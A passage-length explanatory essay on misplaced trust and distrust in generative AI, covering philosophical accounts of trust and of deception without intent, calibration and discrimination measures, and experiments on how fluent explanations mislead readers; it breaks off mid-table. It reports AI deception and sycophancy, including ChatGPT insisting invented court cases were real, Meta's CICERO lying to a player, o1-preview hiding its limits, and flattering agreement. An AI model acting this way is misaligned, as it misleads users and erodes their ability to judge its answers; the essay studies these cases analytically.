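# Misplaced trust and distrust caused by deceptive generative AI, and what justified trust would require

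## What trust is, and when trust or distrust is misplaced

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video based on statistical patterns in their training data. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions on almost any subject. Many of their answers are right, but some are wrong and look just like the right ones, some cite works that do not exist, and some give a false impression even though every statement in them is true. All three kinds of misleading answer count as deception in the broad sense, which covers any misleading appearance or content that causes false beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it.

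Such deception can lead people to trust a source that does not deserve trust on the matter at hand (misplaced trust), or to distrust one that does (misplaced distrust). A patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice has misplaced her trust. If she then refuses to believe her pharmacist, who knows the right dose, her distrust is misplaced.

Reliability is how often a source is right on a given kind of question. Trustworthiness is whatever makes a source deserve trust for a given purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough for trustworthiness. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Duncan Pritchard (2026) holds that a source can be highly likely to be right and still not deserve trust if its answers could easily have been false.

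### Trust, reliance and distrust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. Suppose someone has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off the next poisoner. The customers still rely on the people around them but no longer trust them, because they are counting on fear rather than good will.

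Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by how we may fairly react when things go wrong. We can be betrayed only if we trusted. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier observes, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

Baier's example is a man whose neighbors use his regular habits as a clock. Pritchard applies Baier's test, whether a failure betrays or only disappoints, to devices. A parachute that fails to open disappoints the skydiver's expectations but does not betray her. Pritchard still allows that people can trust a parachute, but he distinguishes object trust, which consists largely of reliance, from interpersonal trust, which requires something more. For example, a client has good reason to rely on a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly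 audits his work, but no reason to place interpersonal trust in him.

Philosophers disagree about what the "something more" is. Katherine Hawley, as Jason D'Cruz explains in *Trust and Distrust*, replaced Baier's good will with commitment. In her example, a colleague always brings too much lunch because she is a bad judge of quantities, so you plan on eating her leftovers. If she finishes everything one day, she owes you no apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's second version, in which you regularly eat together, she describes what she will bring tomorrow, and you say how much you look forward to it. Now she has more or less committed herself, and you may reasonably feel betrayed if you go hungry. Her good will towards you could be the same in both versions, which supports Hawley's account.

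A chatbot seems to have neither good will nor commitments, so many philosophers regard talk of trusting AI as a mistake, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research. The review also gathers evidence that people nevertheless treat AI systems as social agents. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This does not settle whether people ought to talk and think this way. But even if the philosophers are right, people can still misplace trust by believing a chatbot because they think it is sincere.

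Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users place trust in both the assistant and its developers, and that the developers' interests may conflict with the user's. Companies can make commitments and break them. If a firm advertises that doctors have checked its chatbot's medical answers, and no doctor has looked at them, the user can reasonably feel betrayed by the firm.

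Trust usually concerns something in particular. Baier described it as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Later writers mostly put a task in the third place, so that A trusts B to do X. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take this three-place form as basic and derive general trust in a person from it. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. He may well be right about infants, but the three-place form is the one to use for a system that will answer questions about anything, because the same chatbot may deserve trust for translating a paragraph into Spanish and not for finding court decisions on a point of law. Psychologists sometimes ask people "Do you trust ChatGPT?", and people have to average over such tasks somehow to answer.

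Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say she distrusts them to do so, because they never committed to it. She defines distrusting someone to do something as believing that the person has a commitment to do it but not relying on them to meet it. D'Cruz adds that a person may lack the evidence to either trust or distrust, as he does when he considers his colleagues as financial planners. So a person who never asks a chatbot medical questions does not necessarily distrust it. She may have no view of it, or she may have a doctor to ask instead.

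D'Cruz doubts that commitment covers every case. Your nephew, a newly qualified lawyer, might beg to represent you in a difficult trial. You are sure of his commitment, but you turn him down because he lacks experience. If you also think he ought to know how inexperienced he is, your attitude starts to look like distrust. This objection matters for AI because doubts about AI are so often about competence.

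D'Cruz observes that distrust spreads from one area to another more easily than trust does. If I distrust you with the wiring in my house, that is probably because you offered to do it and I suspected that you did not know the limits of your competence. In that case, I cannot count on you to warn me if the plumbing is beyond you too. Someone who catches a chatbot in a confident error about case law could reason similarly. The error is mainly evidence about its reliability on law, but it is also some evidence that the system gives no warning when a question is beyond its competence.

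### The four cases, and the grounds for trust

A source either deserves trust for the matter at hand or does not, and a person may trust it or distrust it. That makes four cases. Trust in a deserving source is well placed, and so is distrust of an undeserving one. The other two are misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, and both are costly. Manzini and colleagues list what too much trust in an AI assistant can bring: people rely on it where that is unsafe, hand over private information, or fall victim to manipulation. With too little trust in a capable assistant they miss out on what it could have done for them, such as making them more productive at work. (Someone with no view either way falls outside the four cases, and may pay the same price.)

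The mismatches arise because people do not perceive trustworthiness directly. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness, the features that make a system worthy of trust, from perceived trustworthiness, the judgement people form from limited cues, often automatically. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but they cannot directly control how trustworthy people think it is.

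In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Judith Simon writes that, with few exceptions, it is appropriate to trust someone or something if and only if they are trustworthy. She does not list the exceptions there, but one candidate from the literature is therapeutic trust. For example, parents sometimes trust a teenager with an important task before she has shown that she deserves it, hoping that the trust will make her more responsible. It is hard to see how this could justify trusting a chatbot, since a user's belief in one answer does not make the next one more accurate.

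Under Simon's rule, trust is appropriate whenever its object is trustworthy, regardless of why the person trusts it. If a man consults an excellent medical reference service because he likes the colour of its logo, his trust is appropriate by this rule. He comes away with a true belief, but only by luck, because he would have trusted a fraudulent service with the same logo just as readily.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted person is trustworthy. The admirer of the logo has trust that is well-grounded but not justified. Conversely, a patient who has seen a doctor's licence and spoken to satisfied patients has good evidence, so her trust is justified, but it is misplaced if the licence turns out to be forged. Manzini and colleagues make the same distinction and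 concede that what ultimately matters is whether the trusted party is trustworthy, but they build their account on the user's evidence because users have nothing else to go on. It seems right to use "justified" in this way, to describe the grounds of a person's trust. Good grounds lower the risk of misplacing trust but do not eliminate it.

Bioethicists who write about medical AI have divided each of the four cases by whether the person's reasons were good, which gives eight cases. Only two of the eight involve trust or distrust that is both well placed and held for good reasons.

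Four patients might respond differently to a well-tested diagnostic system that deserves trust. The first rightly trusts it because of its record, its validation or a regulator's approval. The second trusts it because it is convenient. She gets the same sound recommendation and comes to no harm, but trusting for convenience will not protect her from a convenient system that is unreliable. The third distrusts it because it once gave a dangerous recommendation that departed far from accepted guidelines. He was right to ignore that recommendation, but he loses by ignoring all its other advice. The fourth distrusts it because he thinks the head of the company belongs to a conspiracy.

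Trust and distrust vary in the same way when a system does not deserve trust. Its advice to one patient may happen to match the published guidelines, and she concludes from that single match that she can follow it next time. Another patient trusts the system because he believes the advertising. A patient from an ethnic minority distrusts it because she knows that its developers trained it only on data from other populations, so her distrust is justified. The believer in conspiracies also distrusts this system, but is right only by accident.

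The bioethicists count trust in a source that deserves it as misplaced if the trust rests on bad grounds. It seems clearer to call such trust well placed but unjustified, so that "misplaced" refers only to what the source deserves. They also notice a difficulty in one of their eight cases, a patient who checks every recommendation against the guidelines. They define trust as giving a system discretion, and she gives it none, so by their definition she does not trust it at all. Baier thought that trust might not survive much examination of its grounds. But some precautions are compatible with trust. Parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust her to drive it. A user who spot-checks a chatbot on the questions that matter most is probably closer to those parents than to the patient who checks everything.

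### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring trust requires deciding what counts as trust. Everett and colleagues warn that the trust people report can differ from how they act. In one cross-cultural preprint, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements by about the same amount. For factual answers, it is convenient to measure which ones a person accepts, meaning that she believes them or acts on them, and how confident she is.

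Two measures then come apart. Calibration is the agreement between a person's average level of trust and the source's average accuracy. Discrimination is the share of the right answers that she accepts minus the share of the wrong answers that she accepts:

discrimination = (right answers accepted ÷ all right answers) − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers)

It equals 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for someone who is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers.

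Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 of them right, and that three people use it.

| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90 | 10 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| User B | 80 | 2 | 0.89 − 0.20 ≈ 0.69 |
| User C | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

User A accepts every answer. If she is 90% confident in each one, her average trust matches the system's accuracy exactly, but she still accepts all ten errors. If she is certain of each one, she is also badly calibrated. User C rejects every answer, so he avoids the ten errors but also misses the 90 correct answers. He is no better than User A at telling right answers from wrong ones.

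Someone could be well calibrated without judging the answers at all, by rolling a ten-sided die for each answer and rejecting it whenever the die showed a 1. Out of 100 answers, he would on average accept 90, which matches the system's accuracy, but he would be accepting 81 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. His discrimination would be 0.9 − 0.9, or zero.

This is why neither "more trust" nor "less trust" is a sensible goal. If User B trusted the system more, until she accepted everything, she would gain ten right answers but also eight wrong ones. If she trusted it less, until she accepted nothing, she would avoid two wrong answers but lose 80 right ones. People like the dice-roller accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, so raising or lowering that rate changes both shares equally and leaves their discrimination at zero.

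The stakes affect how much trust is sensible. Suppose each right answer a person accepts adds 1 point to her score and each wrong one subtracts c points. User A then scores 90 − 10c, User B scores 80 − 2c and User C scores 0. When errors are nearly harmless, with c below 1.25, accepting everything as User A does is best. When one error does more harm than 40 right answers do good, rejecting everything as User C does is best. Between those values, User B scores highest. People who could only accept everything or reject everything would do better to accept when c is below 9 and reject when it is above 9. Near that point, they would gain almost nothing from the system either way, while User B would still score about 62.

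User B can do this only if she can notice a difference between right and wrong answers, or check them against something else. If the wrong answers come to look exactly like the right ones and she has nothing to check them against, she will accept both at the same rate. Her discrimination then falls to zero, although the system still gets 90 answers in 100 right.

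## Whether a system without intentions can deceive

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, as Berger (2026) notes in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. A dealer who knowingly sells a rusty car as sound meets this definition. A chatbot that recommends a nonexistent book may not, because philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have beliefs or intentions. If chatbots have neither, we must either say they never deceive or define deception without intent.

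### Simon's case for dropping intent

Judith Simon drops the requirement that deception be intentional, and she gives three reasons in her Blog of the APA essay. First, the harm does not depend on intent. A patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine is just as ill whether a swindler or a chatbot made up the number. Second, we often cannot tell what anyone intended. Simon mentions people who claim that AI systems are conscious, some of whom may believe it while others are misleading their audience. Third, she thinks that dropping intent makes it easier to hold developers responsible for the harm their systems cause.

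Intent is at least as hard to establish in AI systems as in people. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI agents that sent emails containing false claims. One agent's notes, which were part of every prompt it received, recorded both another agent's claim of outside support and a rejection that contradicted it. AI Digest suspected "doublethink" but was not sure, even though it could read the notes.

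Simon grants that intent matters for blame. This is hard to reconcile with her hope of making developers easier to blame, because redefining deception does not make anyone guiltier. But she also wants companies to answer for negligence, which resolves much of the conflict. A developer that knew its chatbot invented doses and released it for medical use anyway is to blame, even if it never meant to mislead anyone.

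She compares the choice to one in discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate treatment, employers discriminate only if they intend to treat a group worse, while under disparate impact it is enough that a practice harms one group more than another. For example, a minimum height for a warehouse job may exclude most women even if the employer never considered them. The women lose the same jobs whether or not the employer intended it, and intent is hard to prove in court.

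American law treats disparate impact more leniently than intentional discrimination. Under the federal Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend a height rule that excludes more women than men by showing that the job requires it, and a woman who proves only disparate impact cannot collect punitive damages. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to fix a misleading chatbot even without proof of intent, and save the heaviest penalties for those who meant to mislead.

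Simon concedes that her concept blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review that also defines deception without intent, admits that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name for cases in which a system has no incentive or instruction to mislead. A survey by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, reported in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), applies the word very broadly. It gave 220 people a list of kinds of deceptive information and asked which they had met in ChatGPT's answers. About 54% reported over-simplification and 42% reported outdated information. By that standard, any source that is out of date is deceptive.

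A definition of deception that does not require intent can still distinguish some mistakes from deception. A patient who misreads a chatbot's correct dose in milligrams as grams has made her own mistake, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong dose in the tone of a pharmacist has misled her. But Simon's concept does not distinguish a system that merely errs from one whose errors serve some purpose, and the two may need different remedies.

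### What people are deceived about

Simon distinguishes four kinds of deception. In one, people think a chatbot is a human, as when a client takes a program for a psychotherapist. In another, they know it is a chatbot but overestimate what it can do. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum found that users of his chatbot ELIZA credited it with intelligence and empathy even when they knew it was a simple program. In a third, people can be deceived about the world by generated content, such as scientific papers with fictitious references or deepfakes (realistic fake pictures and recordings) of politicians.

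The remaining kind concerns what software does once a company has built generative AI into it. A search engine finds texts that already exist, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, composes new ones. Simon asks how a user of an email program that combines the two can be certain that an old message she "finds" existed before she searched. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their users also have to work out which sentences come from a web page and which the model added.

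One conversation can involve several of these kinds. A client who believes that a human therapist is writing to her will probably also believe that he understands her, and may believe his advice for that reason. A notice that she is talking to a machine corrects the first belief but may leave the others unchanged, as Weizenbaum discovered.

### Indifference to truth

Pritchard thinks that definitions without intent, such as Simon's, muddle the issue. He argues that a generative system that invents a fact is neither like an expert who tries to tell the truth and gets confused nor like a liar who says what he believes to be false. He points out that the system usually retracts the invented fact as soon as the user challenges it, whereas a deceiver would be expected to stick to the story. Pritchard concludes that such errors reveal "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon.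 The system has learned to produce answers that look like an expert's, and an answer doesn't have to be accurate to meet the standard it has learned.

Pritchard allows that the system could be trying to deceive and doing it badly, but finds this much less plausible, especially since real deceit seems to require a sophisticated psychology that generative AI appears to lack.

However, systems do not always retract false statements. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The AI Incident Database reproduces an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT whether one of these cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and said the case was on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said the other cases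 were real. The law firm Proskauer, summarising the judge's opinion, writes that the system "doubles down", as Pritchard would expect a deceiver to do.

This is one exchange with a system from 2023, and Pritchard claims only that systems *usually* retract. The exchange also does not show that ChatGPT meant to deceive. A model trained to continue text plausibly could deny or apologise, depending on its training and the wording of the question, so its response to a challenge is weak evidence for or against an intention to deceive.

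In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". The researchers selected wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. As the models continued writing, they retracted only 1.5% to 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The results may complicate Pritchard's premise, but they do not test it directly because nobody challenged the models.

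The reason the models failed to retract matters more for his argument. Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity. On the models' own answers, it predicted whether a model would retract better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Pushing that activity towards the "wrong" side made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and pushing it the other way almost stopped them from retracting. Yang and Jia conclude that the models momentarily "believed" their wrong answers. "Believed" may be too strong a word, and larger models that reason at length may behave differently. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, some invented facts resemble honest confusion, a possibility Pritchard rules out.

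Systems can also retract true statements. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it broke the rules. In five tests for hallucination (the confident invention of facts), it confessed to an invention it had not made in 11% of cases. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* describes informal trials in which the chatbot DeepSeek often acknowledged a correction and then kept making the error. An apology may therefore reflect training to apologise. If anything, a system that retracts true answers as well as false ones is better evidence of indifference to truth than one that retracts only its errors.

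Without the premise about retraction, Pritchard's denial of deceit rests on his claim about the psychology that deceit requires. That claim may well be correct, but Simon can accept it, because she does not say that chatbots have the psychology of liars.

### Definitions by effect and by function

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also defines deception without reference to intent but gives a more exact test. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". In those conditions, she has seen all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or reaches the right answer.

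Suppose a woman thinks a used car is 50% likely to be sound, and would think it 60% likely after reading everything available about it. A statement that tends to lower her estimate to 40% or raise it to 90% is deceptive, because it moves her further from 60%. One that tends to raise it to 65% is not deceptive, because it moves her closer.

Tarsney measures deception against the person's own considered beliefs because he does not want AI systems to manage people for their own good. If deception meant only leading people away from what the evidence supports, a system could hide the side effects of vaccines to make people rightly believe that vaccines are generally safe, and that would not count as deception. But if someone is so attached to a false belief that she would keep it after reading everything, Tarsney's definition implies that even an accurate statement deceives her if it weakens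 that belief.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by its function, as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. It only has to produce false beliefs in a regular pattern that we can explain by an outcome involved in its training or operation, such as winning a game or pleasing users. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. After CICERO broke down for ten minutes, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, which may have helped it win the player's trust.

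Whether a system counts as deceptive depends largely on how one describes the outcome. Park and colleagues count a model's repetition of popular misconceptions as deception, because the model is imitating human text rather than pursuing accuracy. They do not count confabulations (invented facts) as systematic manipulation. Yet a model that invents a reference may also be imitating text, since scholarly writing is full of references. Another survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), borrows from research on animal signals and requires that the outcome benefit the system. One would then have to establish what could benefit a chatbot.

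Berger thinks such definitions are too broad to pick out the most dangerous cases. He criticises Tarsney's definition and the one in Dung (2025), *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, which requires at a minimum that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Berger calls deception strategic only if the system represents the claim as false, represents its behaviour as making the other party believe the claim, and has something that works like a desire for that result. These states need only guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do, and he thinks even a thermostat has very simple states of this kind.

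OpenAI's model o1-preview may have met part of this definition. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* (2024), researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. Its written reasoning stated that it could not open web addresses, but its answer left this out. This is some evidence that the model represented its own limits, but it does not show that the model represented what the user would believe or worked towards producing that belief.

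### Four test cases

Consider a chatbot that invents a citation, one that flatters a user by agreeing with him, one that openly identifies itself as AI but seems to care, and one that selects true statements in a misleading way. By the traditional definition, a system without intentions deceives nobody in any of these cases, although a person who uses it might. The other definitions give these results:

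| Case | Simon | Tarsney | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Yes | Yes | Not as mere confabulation |
| Flattering agreement | Yes, if the user believes something false | Yes, if it moves his belief the wrong way | Yes, as a regular pattern |
| Disclosed chatbot that seems to care | Yes, if the user believes that it cares | Depends on what she would believe if fully informed | Yes, if the false belief serves an outcome such as longer use |
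| Misleading selection of truths | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is systematic and serves an outcome |

Tarsney's treatment of the invented citation is not entirely consistent. A library catalogue would show the user that the work does not exist, so the citation is deceptive by his definition, because it moves her away from what she would believe if she were informed. Yet he also treats hallucination as a problem of capability that should shrink as systems improve, and deception as a problem of alignment, meaning what systems are disposed to do, that will grow more serious. For Park and colleagues, whether the citation is deceptive could depend on how the system was trained. If people rating its answers during training preferred those with references, real or not, then inventing references may have become a way of winning approval.

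Flattery is the clearest case for the functional definition. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his weak business plan and it calls the plan excellent. Park and colleagues count sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of accuracy, as deception. By Tarsney's definition, the praise misleads the man about the plan if he was unsure of it, but not if he was already certain it was excellent, because then the praise doesn't change his opinion, though he may lose a chance to reconsider. Even then, the chatbot deceives him if he comes to believe that an independent judge agrees with him.

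The chatbot that seems to care might label itself as AI and then tell its user that it has been worried about her. If she enjoys the message as she would a novel, she believes nothing false. If she thinks that it really worries, Simon would count her as deceived about what AI can do. For Tarsney, whether she is deceived depends on what she would conclude after reading everything available about such systems. Since experts disagree about whether AI systems have mental states, two users might reach different conclusions, so the same message could deceive one and not the other.

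Tarsney uses a separate term, manipulation, for statements that move people towards choices they would regard as worse under semi-ideal conditions. The term fits the case of a user who believes nothing false about the chatbot but spends every evening with it and would regret this if better informed. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) emphasises that users take part in their own deception. It suggests adding friction to such conversations through greater awareness and tools that let users intervene.

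A chatbot could also mislead through its selection of truths, as when a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that a car won a safety award but omits that a rival car won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney's definition easily covers this, but it also covers an honest summary that happens to leave the same impression. Because every short answer leaves something out, the functional definition directs attention to whether the omissions regularly favour the cars that the retailer most wants to sell. Pritchard accepts that accurate statements can deceive, but only when someone arranges them with the intent to mislead. By his standard, the retailer could be deceiving its customers through the chatbot, but the chatbot itself would not be deceiving them.

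### Consequences for trust, blame and remedy

A false belief about a source can lead people to misplace their trust whether or not anyone intended to mislead them, so the broad sense of deception is the right one for describing that effect. But users deciding what to believe next still need to know why a system produces falsehoods. A system that is indifferent to truth might be wrong about anything, while one that misleads customers to sell cars may be accurate about grammar. Asking the second system more questions about cars will not help much if the pressure to sell shapes every answer. Tarsney also allows that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances.

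Whether the user has been betrayed is a separate question. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) defines epistemic betrayal as selecting and managing misleading outputs, despite more transparent alternatives, when people depend on the system for knowledge. This definition does not require the system to have mental states. It usefully describes a failure, but the failure is not betrayal in Baier's sense, because it involves no good will that the user could have counted on.

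In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), the judge found that the lawyers had acted in subjective bad faith and imposed a $5,000 sanction, for which their firm was also liable. He did not need to find that ChatGPT intended anything, because the intent that mattered was the lawyers'. The users whom Zhan and colleagues surveyed and interviewed assigned responsibility for deceptive answers to developers and hosting platforms, and to a lesser extent to users. These views reflect what users think is fair and do not establish who could have prevented a given error.

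Negligence is usually a better standard for blaming developers of misleading systems than intent or effects alone. Judging only by intent would excuse developers who carelessly release a misleading system, while judging only by effects would blame them even for errors they could not have prevented. Lawmakers can also combine intent and effect. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act, quoted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), prohibited "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that had either the objective or the effect of distorting people's decisions in significantly harmful ways.

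The remedy depends even more on the cause. If an invented citation is a plain error, developers need to make the system more accurate or train it to say when it lacks an answer. Greater accuracy alone may not stop flattery, because a more capable system that has learned to please users could flatter them more effectively. Its developers would have to change what they reward in training. If a system deceives strategically in Berger's sense, researchers have reason to look for the internal states that guide it. A label saying "this is AI" does not help a user who already knows that and still believes the chatbot cares.

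Checking each sentence for accuracy also won't reveal a misleading selection of truths. Tarsney therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that add missing context to what other systems produce. He also suggests requiring generated content to come with the name of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The customer could then read the prompt to see whether the retailer had told its chatbot to leave out the rival's award.

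## How fluent and confident answers separate trust from reliability

People usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they cannot judge a reply against the truth. Unless they check it elsewhere, they have to go by signs of reliability such as fluency or confidence. These signs used to help because people who do not know a subject find it hard to write like experts, but language models can write like experts even when their answers are wrong.

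### Good informants and signs that are hard to fake

The philosopher Edward Craig thought that we have a concept of knowledge because we need to recognise good sources. *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) summarises his theory. Craig imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching the village has to pick out a person who can tell her. A good informant is honest, available, understandable, able to convince her, and as likely to be right as her needs require. She must also be able to recognise him as a good informant, which requires "indicator-properties" that she can detect and that correlate closely with being right. Sitting at the top of a tree is one such property when the question is about tigers.

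A chatbot meets several of Craig's conditions unusually well. It is available at any hour, easy to understand and often convincing, but none of this makes its answers right. The hard condition is that users must be able to recognize when a source is likely to be right. Craig observed that people also come to treat a recommendation as a sign of this, so a user might trust a chatbot because her colleagues speak well of it. But a recommendation covers the source as a whole. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, she still needs to know which answers are wrong.

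Signs of trustworthiness can also lose their value when untrustworthy sources imitate them. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill studied how taxi drivers in Belfast and New York decide which passengers to pick up. In *Conceptualising Trust and Deception* (Möllering, Wheeler and colleagues, 2015), the trust researcher Guido Möllering explains their theory that trust should rest on signs that are hard or very costly to fake. If older passengers are generally more trustworthy, a driver can use age as a sign, because a young robber would find it hard to pass for seventy. A friendly greeting is a much weaker sign, because a robber can give one as easily as anyone else.

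A clear, well-organised page on inheritance tax used to be fairly good evidence that its writer knew some tax law, because someone who knew none would have struggled to write it. A chatbot can produce such a page just as easily whether its figures are right or wrong, so polished writing loses its value as evidence of knowledge even when nobody is trying to deceive the reader.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) builds on Gambetta's account of a "mimic" who chooses signals to deceive a "dupe". In its model, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, and even moderately accurate detection can keep mimicry rare. This is less reassuring for chatbot users than for taxi drivers, because a robber posing as a passenger has reason to fear being recognised, while a chatbot loses nothing when a user finds an error. The company that trains the chatbot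 may lose something, but only if users notice the errors and leave, or if someone else counts them.

Möllering finds the theory too rationalistic. Passengers on a Saturday night give off many conflicting signs, and he cites research suggesting that driver and passenger often work out how far to trust each other during the ride. He also mentions a headline about 114 taxi drivers with criminal pasts who had received council licences. A licence should be hard to fake, but it is little use to a passenger if the council grants it carelessly. A sign therefore has to be hard to fake and also accompany deserving sources more often than undeserving ones.

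### What a sign is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much a sign should change a reader's confidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For this calculation, an answer is reliable if it is right. The prior odds are the odds that an answer is reliable before the reader considers the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the sign accompanies reliable answers than unreliable ones.

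Suppose that half of all answers are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable answers and 30% of the unreliable ones are polished. Out of 100 reliable and 100 unreliable answers, 120 would be polished, and 90 of those would be reliable. A polished style would therefore justify 75% confidence in an answer, up from 50%.

Now suppose people start using language models, so that 90% of the unreliable answers are polished too. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and polish no longer helps the reader distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones.

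| | Reliable answers that are polished | Unreliable answers that are polished | Likelihood ratio | Confidence a polished answer deserves | Confidence a plain answer deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| After | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

For a reader who accepts only polished answers, the change reduces discrimination from 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to zero, although the share of correct answers stays the same.

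If he keeps his old habit, he will give polished answers 75% confidence, which is 25 points too much. He will give plain answers only 12.5% when they now deserve 50%, so he will distrust knowledgeable people who write plainly. Another reader might decide that polish is a sign of fakery and give polished answers 25% confidence, which is 25 points too little. The two readers make opposite errors because both still treat style as evidence.

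An answer can be reliable even if its polish is no evidence that it is. If a system is right 90% of the time, its polished answers still deserve 90% confidence, and the old habit of treating polish as evidence would raise this only to about 96%. On a subject where the system is right 20% of the time, the same habit would raise confidence from 20% to about 43%. The habit therefore does less damage with a source that is nearly always right than with one that is often wrong.

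Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. A reader who notices good grammar, a tidy layout and an assured tone might treat each as a separate sign of reliability with a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, she would reach 27 to 1, or 96% confidence. That would make sense only if the three signs were independent, but a language model tends to produce them together.

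### Experiments on explanations, length and manner

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, with an answer and an explanation from one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o), and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. The participants did not see this internal confidence.

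The researchers measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, and the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore held information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and most of it did not reach the reader.

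The participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This result needs some caution, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 55% of the questions right, and participants may have expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use. But that expectation would not explain why participants were so bad at telling which answers were right.

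In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models begin each explanation by saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of about nine words to an explanation of around 100. They assigned these styles regardless of whether the answer was right. People were more confident both in answers that sounded sure and in those with longer explanations. The extra text did not help them spot errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that the researchers' analysis attributes to chance. In the model above, people treated length as a sign with a likelihood ratio above 1 when the real ratio was about 1.

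The models in these experiments are old, and a direct repetition with the strongest models of 2026 seems to be lacking. Related experiments with newer systems give a more mixed picture. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Their reported results imply these rates of acceptance:

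| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
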